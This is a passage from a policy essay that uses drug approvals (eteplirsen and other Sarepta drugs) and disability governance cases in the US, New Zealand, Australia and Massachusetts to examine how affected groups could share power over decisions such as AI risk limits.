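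Sarepta, the maker of eteplirsen, based its application mainly on a study of 12 boys. In a later group of 12, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks. At a hearing in April 2016, more than 50 people spoke, most of them patients, parents and others who wanted the drug approved. The FDA's advisers voted 7 to 6 that the increase in dystrophin was not good enough evidence of a likely benefit. The agency's own reviewers agreed, but Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, overruled them, and the FDA approved the drug that September. Ellis Unger, a senior reviewer, appealed unsuccessfully to the head of the agency.

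The drug received accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early signs of benefit if it agrees to gather more evidence. Critics thought the FDA had given in to a campaign by families whose hopes matched the company's commercial interests. Families replied that waiting for better evidence would also do harm, because boys would lose muscle they could not regain. Parents said they had watched their sons keep abilities that the disease normally takes away. They also rejected the idea that their demands came from industry, since they had wanted a treatment long before any company offered one.

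The families' argument about waiting is serious, particularly for a drug with few known dangers. The parents' observations were much weaker evidence, because the disease progresses at different speeds and hopeful parents may see improvements that are not there. Families had a good claim to say how much uncertainty they would accept, but it takes a controlled trial to find out whether 0.44% of normal dystrophin helps a boy walk.

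Such a trial has still not taken place for eteplirsen. A later study gave the drug to 79 boys, but its untreated boys had other mutations and a different course of disease, so they were not a fair comparison. BioPharma Dive reported that the FDA asked Sarepta only to study whether higher doses work better, not whether the drug slows the disease. That trial began in July 2020, with a target of 160 participants and an estimated completion date of 31 October 2026, according to Patient.info. It compares the usual dose with two higher ones. If all three doses performed equally well, the trial would not show whether any of them was better than no treatment.

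The FDA also gave accelerated approval to two similar Sarepta drugs, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, because they raised dystrophin. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that they had missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial, which measured how quickly boys could climb four steps after 96 weeks. The trial included 225 boys, according to a company letter to families published by Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), an American patient group. The company blamed missed doses and inactivity during the COVID-19 pandemic. Duchenne UK, a British charity, told readers that the FDA may withdraw a drug if such a study fails to confirm a benefit. None of these drugs is approved for use in Britain outside trials.

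The FDA has instead accepted Sarepta's applications to convert both approvals into full ones, with a decision due by 28 February 2027, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Accepts sNDAs for Sarepta's AMONDYS 45 and VYONDYS 53* (2026). BioCentury's *Will Sarepta’s confirmatory misses test FDA’s resolve on clinical outcomes?* (2025) observed that past FDA leaders had often seemed to make exceptions for the company's Duchenne drugs. Sarepta's chief executive, Doug Ingram, said the agency had told the company it would seek withdrawal only "in a scenario where no relevant analysis would confirm a clinical benefit". That standard is very easy to meet, because even a drug that did nothing would have a 64% chance of meeting it if 20 independent analyses each had a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the drug.

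The original bargain with families, early access in return for later evidence, was sensible. It failed because the FDA never required conclusive evidence, while Sarepta's four Duchenne products came to earn nearly $2 billion a year. If a regulator allowed an AI model's release on similar terms, it would need to specify the test beforehand and set a date when permission would lapse unless the developer had passed.

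## Disability organisations with a share of decision power

The patients and families who fought over natalizumab and eteplirsen could testify, but other people made the decision. In some countries disabled people have gained a larger role, including a treaty right to be consulted, majorities on the boards of some services and, in New Zealand, a part in running a government programme. They have used this power to make decisions about support, money and treatment, never to set an acceptable probability of disaster. Still, affected groups rarely hold formal power over decisions about themselves, and these cases now provide a record of what such groups could stop.

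### What the disability convention requires

The legal basis is the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, adopted in 2006. Under Article 4(3), governments must "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organisations, in decisions that concern them. Article 33(3) gives civil society, and disabled people's organisations in particular, a part in monitoring whether governments comply, but neither article grants a vote or a veto.

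The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a group of independent experts, oversees the treaty and publishes guidance on interpreting it, which carries weight but does not bind national courts. Its *General comment No. 7* (2018) distinguishes organisations run by disabled people from those that work "for" them. Disabled people lead, direct and govern the first kind and make up a clear majority of its members. The second kind provides services to disabled people or speaks on their behalf. The committee wants governments to give priority to organisations that disabled people run. Relatives' groups also count when they support people with intellectual disabilities or dementia, or disabled children, but their job is to help those people speak for themselves.

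The ranking is meant to guard against capture. A charity that runs care homes loses income if the government decides that care homes are too dangerous, so its advice on that question is suspect even if its staff are sincere. Residents have no such income to protect. But an organisation that disabled people control still needs funding, and if that comes from the government, its leaders may hesitate to criticise the government, just as patient groups may hesitate to criticise the drug companies that fund them. The committee therefore asks governments to pay for an organisation's running costs as well as for single projects, and to let it choose its own campaigns, but the guidance cannot force a hostile government to keep paying.

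Two further points in the guidance would matter for any affected community. If a government and disabled people disagree about whether a measure affects disabled people, the government must consult them unless it proves that the measure would not affect them disproportionately. If officials fail to consult, the remedies could include suspending the process, sending it back to an earlier stage or quashing the decision. A similar rule for AI would let a court throw out a risk limit that a regulator had adopted without consulting the people exposed to the risk. The court could not set a stricter limit itself, though, and the regulator could adopt the same limit again after consulting properly.

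New Zealand and Australia have ratified the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so disabled Americans depend on domestic law.

### Boards with a disabled majority

American law, unlike the convention, gives disabled people control of some organisations. Disabled activists opened a centre for independent living in Berkeley, California, in 1972 to help people live in their own homes instead of institutions. The federal government now funds several hundred such centres. Under the Rehabilitation Act, a centre's board must be its main governing body, and people with significant disabilities must hold a majority of the seats. Disabled people must also hold most staff jobs and most decision-making positions.

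On a board of 11, passing or defeating a proposal takes six votes. A majority of six disabled members can decide the outcome on their own if they agree, while two disabled members would need four allies every time.

These boards run their own centres, but Congress decides how much money there is. Since 2014 the centres have also had a say in how each state uses its share. A state official, the chair of a state council whose members are mostly disabled, and at least 51% of the directors of the state's centres must all sign the state's plan. The directors can therefore block a plan they dislike, but a state without an approved plan may lose its federal money, some of which supports the people the directors want to protect.

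It is hard to say whether disabled-majority boards make better decisions. National evaluations have relied heavily on surveys of people who used the centres, and people who got nothing from a centre are less likely to stay in touch with it. Even with better surveys, evaluators could not compare these centres with similar federally funded ones that lack a disabled majority, because every centre that takes this money must have one.

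### New Zealand's programme and its ministry

New Zealand tried to share power over its disability support system. In 2011 a working group that included disabled people and family members proposed Enabling Good Lives, an approach that would let disabled people decide how to use their support money instead of taking whatever services officials had bought. The government tested it in Christchurch from 2013, in Waikato from 2015 and in the MidCentral region from 2018. Leadership groups of disabled people, families and service providers worked with officials on how each site should run. In July 2022 the government created Whaikaha, the Ministry of Disabled People. According to Whaikaha's *Update of Individualised Funding and Purchasing Guidelines*, the ministry's purpose was to work with disabled people and their families to transform the support system along the lines of Enabling Good Lives.

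Evaluators of the test sites mostly interviewed and surveyed participants, many of whom reported more choice and control. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Participants were not randomly assigned to the sites. They also got flexible budgets and shared governance together, so the evaluations cannot show which of the two helped. Most people would probably welcome a flexible budget regardless of who designed it.

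A shortage of money tested the shared power on 18 March 2024, when the ministry narrowed what people could buy with their flexible funding. Whaikaha's *Purchasing Rules and Equipment and Modification Services (EMS) Update* (2024) explained that the ministry had to manage increasing demand while it worked with disabled people on longer-term plans to keep as much flexibility as possible. The ministry therefore imposed the restriction before the joint planning. The UN committee had already described participation as an immediate duty that governments may not limit for budgetary reasons, so a shortage of money might justify a cut but not a failure to consult.

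In April the ministry issued further guidance on the new rules and drafted answers for its minister to use, which it has since published (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). If the minister was asked whether there had been any consultation on the guidance, the suggested answer was that questions and feedback from the disability community and providers had informed it. Reading complaints about a rule after imposing it is useful, but it falls far short of sharing the decision, as co-governance requires.

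An independent review followed, and in September 2024 the government moved the support services and their budget from Whaikaha to the much larger Ministry of Social Development. According to *5 Things to Do Before Your Disabled Child Turns 16*, a guide for parents, the social development ministry handles the funding, while Whaikaha keeps strategy, monitoring and the Enabling Good Lives framework. Whaikaha thus lost control of the spending, which had been the main reason for wanting a ministry for disabled people.

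Some of the lost freedom has returned. In September 2025 the minister announced that the 2024 rules would be removed, and Disability Support Services' *Flexible funding purchasing rules removed 1 April* confirmed this in 2026. The minister said the removal responded to feedback from more than 1,800 disabled people, relatives and carers, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Major changes for disability support system*. She also defended the 2024 decisions as necessary "to limit ongoing acceleration of costs".

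The feedback may well have mattered, but by then the government had found other ways to limit costs. Inside Government (2026) quoted the announcement, which credited the support service with stronger budgeting and financial controls. When the purchasing rules ended, disabled people could again choose what to buy, but their allocated budgets stayed the same and officials still decided how much each person could spend. An AI regulator would divide power in the same way if it let the public choose among safeguards but set the risk limit itself.

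Disabled people kept a smaller power throughout, which comes closer to what Article 33(3) describes. In 2021 a coalition of disabled people's organisations asked the Donald Beasley Institute, a research body, to begin a third round of monitoring led by disabled people, and chose disability support as the subject. When disabled people choose what to investigate, a government cannot steer monitors away from its failures. But the monitors can only report, and their work did not stop the 2024 restrictions.

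### Australia's assessments

Australian disability groups had no comparable share in government, yet they helped defeat a major reform. The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which began in 2013, gives people with significant and permanent disabilities an individual budget for support. In 2020 the federal government announced that contractors would use standard questionnaires to assess people, in place of reports from their own doctors and therapists.

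A reasonable argument for this was that a standard assessment might treat people more equally, since those who could pay for detailed specialist reports had an advantage over those who could not. Disability groups answered that a stranger could not understand a complicated disability in a few hours, and they suspected that the real purpose was to cut budgets. The scheme's own Independent Advisory Council, whose members include disabled people, advised the government not to go ahead with the plan in its existing form.

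In July 2021 the federal minister, Linda Reynolds, dropped the plan after a meeting with her state and territory counterparts. The disability groups had persuaded the public and many politicians, but they had no vote. The states, which help to pay for the scheme, did have one, since the federal government needs their agreement to change its most important rules. An affected group without a veto can therefore still win by persuading somebody who has one. People at risk from a frontier model would find this harder, because no state or other public body currently has to agree before an American company trains it.

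The victory did not settle how budgets would be set. In 2023 a government-commissioned review recommended a new method, and in August 2024 parliament passed a law that bases budgets on an assessment of each person's support needs. In September 2025 the agency that runs the scheme chose I-CAN, a standard interview-based questionnaire, for these assessments and planned to start using it in mid-2026. I-CAN covers what support a person needs, whereas the 2021 assessments concentrated on what a person could do. But a standard assessment would again determine people's budgets.

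The Guardian reported in December 2025 that a computer program would turn the assessments into budgets, that staff would have no discretion to change the results, and that the appeals tribunal would lose its power to set a different budget. Such a system has the benefit of consistency, but whoever writes the formula decides how much money each answer is worth. Similarly, whoever combines experts' estimates of an AI risk can decide whether a model passes. Disabled people who sit on an advisory council or help test the questionnaire have little influence over budgets unless they can also see and challenge the formula.

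### The shock devices in Massachusetts

Disabled people in New Zealand and Australia mostly agreed about what they wanted. The case of the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, is harder. The centre looks after people with developmental disabilities and severe behavioural problems. Some wear a device that staff use to shock them through the skin when they hit themselves or attack others. The pain is meant to interrupt the behaviour and eventually teach the person to avoid it. No other facility in the United States is known to use such devices for this purpose. In July 2021, 51 residents, all adults, were on the device, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021).

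Disability groups, including the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, which is run by autistic people, have campaigned for years to end the practice. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Civil Liberties Union joined them in a 2023 letter calling for a ban, according to Disability Scoop's *Advocates Call On FDA To Reissue Ban On Shock Devices* (2023). But parents of residents told the courts that the devices were the only option left for their children, Courthouse News reported. People have blinded themselves or broken bones through self-injury, and a parent who has seen this may consider the shocks less harmful.

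#### The regulator's finding

The FDA can ban a medical device that presents "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury" if changing the label cannot fix the problem. This risk threshold is stated in words and doesn't specify a probability. As FDA's *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024) explains, the agency compares a device's risks and benefits with those of the alternatives that doctors currently use. It doesn't have to prove that the device has hurt anyone.

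The FDA found that the shocks can cause burns, tissue damage, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. It thought staff probably underreported the harms, and some recipients have difficulty communicating. The shocks stopped the behaviour immediately in some people, but the agency found no good evidence of a lasting effect. It concluded that other treatments, which look for the causes of the behaviour and teach alternatives, generally work even in some of the most difficult cases.

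The research behind this is weak. The FDA considered five new studies before its 2024 proposal. The centre's staff wrote or co-wrote four of them, and the agency said these four had many of the same serious limitations as the centre's earlier material. None of the five was a randomised trial. The families' testimony is better evidence that their relatives' injuries stopped than that only this treatment could have stopped them. On balance, the FDA's finding looks right, because a treatment that works by causing pain should require strong evidence of benefit, and the centre has had decades to produce it.

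#### Twelve years without a halt

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | Most members of an expert panel urge the FDA to ban the devices |
| April 2016 | The FDA proposes a ban |
| March 2020 | The FDA issues the ban |
| July 2021 | A federal appeals court overturns it |
| December 2022 | Congress changes the law to allow it |
| March 2024 | The FDA proposes the ban again |
| May 2026 | The FDA misses its own target date for a decision |

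The panel's members were not asked to vote on a ban, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA took nearly six years to act on their advice.

The centre and the residents' parents and guardians then sued, and won by two votes to one. The FDA had banned the devices for self-injury and aggression while leaving similar devices legal for other purposes, such as helping people to stop smoking. Writing for the majority, Sentelle (2021) held that banning a device for one purpose regulated the practice of medicine, which the law did not allow the FDA to do. The court did not find that the devices were safe. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Judge Rotenburg Center v. Food and Drug Administration*, the chief judge, Sri Srinivasan, dissented, arguing that an agency with the power to ban a device completely could also ban it for some uses. The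 following year, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to do so.

Nearly 200 organisations urged the FDA in December 2024 to finish banning shock devices, according to ANCOR's *Advocates Call on FDA to Expedite Ban on Shock Devices* (2024). In May 2026 the government's agenda listed a final rule for that month, as Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported. May ended without a decision, according to a report from the start of June that JBizNews reposted, and the devices remained in use.

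Cost does not explain the delay. In its main estimate, the FDA expected a ban to cost about $4.6 million a year, largely because residents might have to move elsewhere. That is around $90,000 for each of roughly 50 people, but the total is trivial for a national regulator's rule.

The device stays in use while the FDA holds hearings, reads comments and defends itself in court, so in practice every delay favours continued use. This happens even though the FDA can act on a risk without waiting for proof of injury, which seems to put the burden of proof on the device's defenders. FDA's *Medical Device Bans* explains that a proposed ban can take effect as soon as the agency publishes it, if the danger is serious enough, but the FDA has not used that option here. A similar process for AI would be almost useless without that option, since a model could be obsolete long before the regulator finished.

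#### Whose voice counts

Each side in the dispute can claim to represent the people at risk. Under the UN committee's test, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network ranks above the centre, which provides the service, and the parents, whose role is to help their relatives express their own views. The families can reply that an autistic adult who can run a national campaign may have very different needs from a resident with the same disability who cannot speak and bangs his head against walls.

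That reply has force, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the parents. Some former recipients of the shocks, who know what the device feels like, want a ban. Parents love their children, but they also depend on the centre because few other places would take their children. This painful conflict of interest can affect their judgement even when they act in good faith.

The current residents are the people most affected, and their views are the hardest to learn. Massachusetts requires a judge to authorise the treatment for each of them, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Medical Device Ban Overturned For the First Time* (2021), whose publisher helped to represent the centre. The judge is supposed to work out what the resident would choose if able. It is right to focus on the resident's own wishes, but somebody else still decides what they are. An AI catastrophe could also harm many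 people who can't speak for themselves, such as small children and future generations, and rival organisations would claim to speak for them too.

The FDA could have handled the families better. Disability Scoop's *FDA Bans Devices Used To Shock Those With Developmental Disabilities* reported in 2020 that the centre complained officials had refused to visit or meet the affected parents. A meeting would probably not have changed the parents' minds, but the agency was about to take away a treatment they considered essential, and listening to them would have taken little effort.

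### What power lasted, and what it achieved

In each of these cases the group that objected and the body that could stop the decision were different, except in the American centres.

| Decision | Formal power of disabled people's bodies | Who could stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an American centre runs | Majority of the board | The board | Disabled members control the centre |
| New Zealand's 2024 funding rules | Advice and shared planning | Ministers | The rules lasted two years |
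| Australia's 2021 assessments | Advice | Federal and state ministers | Ministers dropped the plan |
| Shock devices | Comments to the FDA | The FDA, subject to the courts | Still in use in June 2026 |

Nearly all the evidence here comes from single cases, but there is a randomised comparison on the related question of whether disabled people make good decisions about their own care. In the Cash and Counseling programme in Arkansas, researchers randomly assigned 2,008 older and disabled adults either to manage a budget for their care or to use an agency as usual. Leslie Foster and colleagues (2003) found that those who managed their own budget were much more satisfied and had fewer unmet needs, with no sign of harm to their health or safety. This is good evidence against the assumption that professionals must decide for people. It is less relevant to a shared risk limit, because a person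 who hires a bad carer bears most of the consequences, while a group that sets a lax limit for AI also exposes everyone else to the risk.

The New Zealand case is the most instructive on legitimacy. Disabled people were furious about the 2024 restrictions even though a ministry created for them made the announcement. A body's name and purpose evidently do not make its unwelcome decisions acceptable. This fits the survey experiments in which people cared more about the outcome than the procedure. But the ministry had not involved disabled people in the decision and had limited control over its budget, so the case cannot show how they would have reacted to the same cuts from a body they controlled.

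The evidence on capture is even thinner. The UN committee bases its distinction on a sound argument about incentives, not on a comparison of how the two kinds of organisation behave. The shock-device campaign provides a counterexample: ANCOR, which represents service providers, took the same side as the organisations run by disabled people. But its members do not use the devices and had nothing to lose. A better test would compare how both kinds of organisation respond when a proposal threatens providers' income.

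How easily a government can take back power it has shared depends on whether that power is written into law. New Zealand's ministry could narrow the funding rules with a notice, and the government moved the support budget elsewhere within six months. A statute requires the disabled majorities on American boards, so removing them would take an act of Congress and a public argument. If people at risk from AI gained seats on the body that sets a risk limit, their seats, their funding and a right to go to court would need to be written into law. A later parliament could still repeal all three, but it would have to do so openly.
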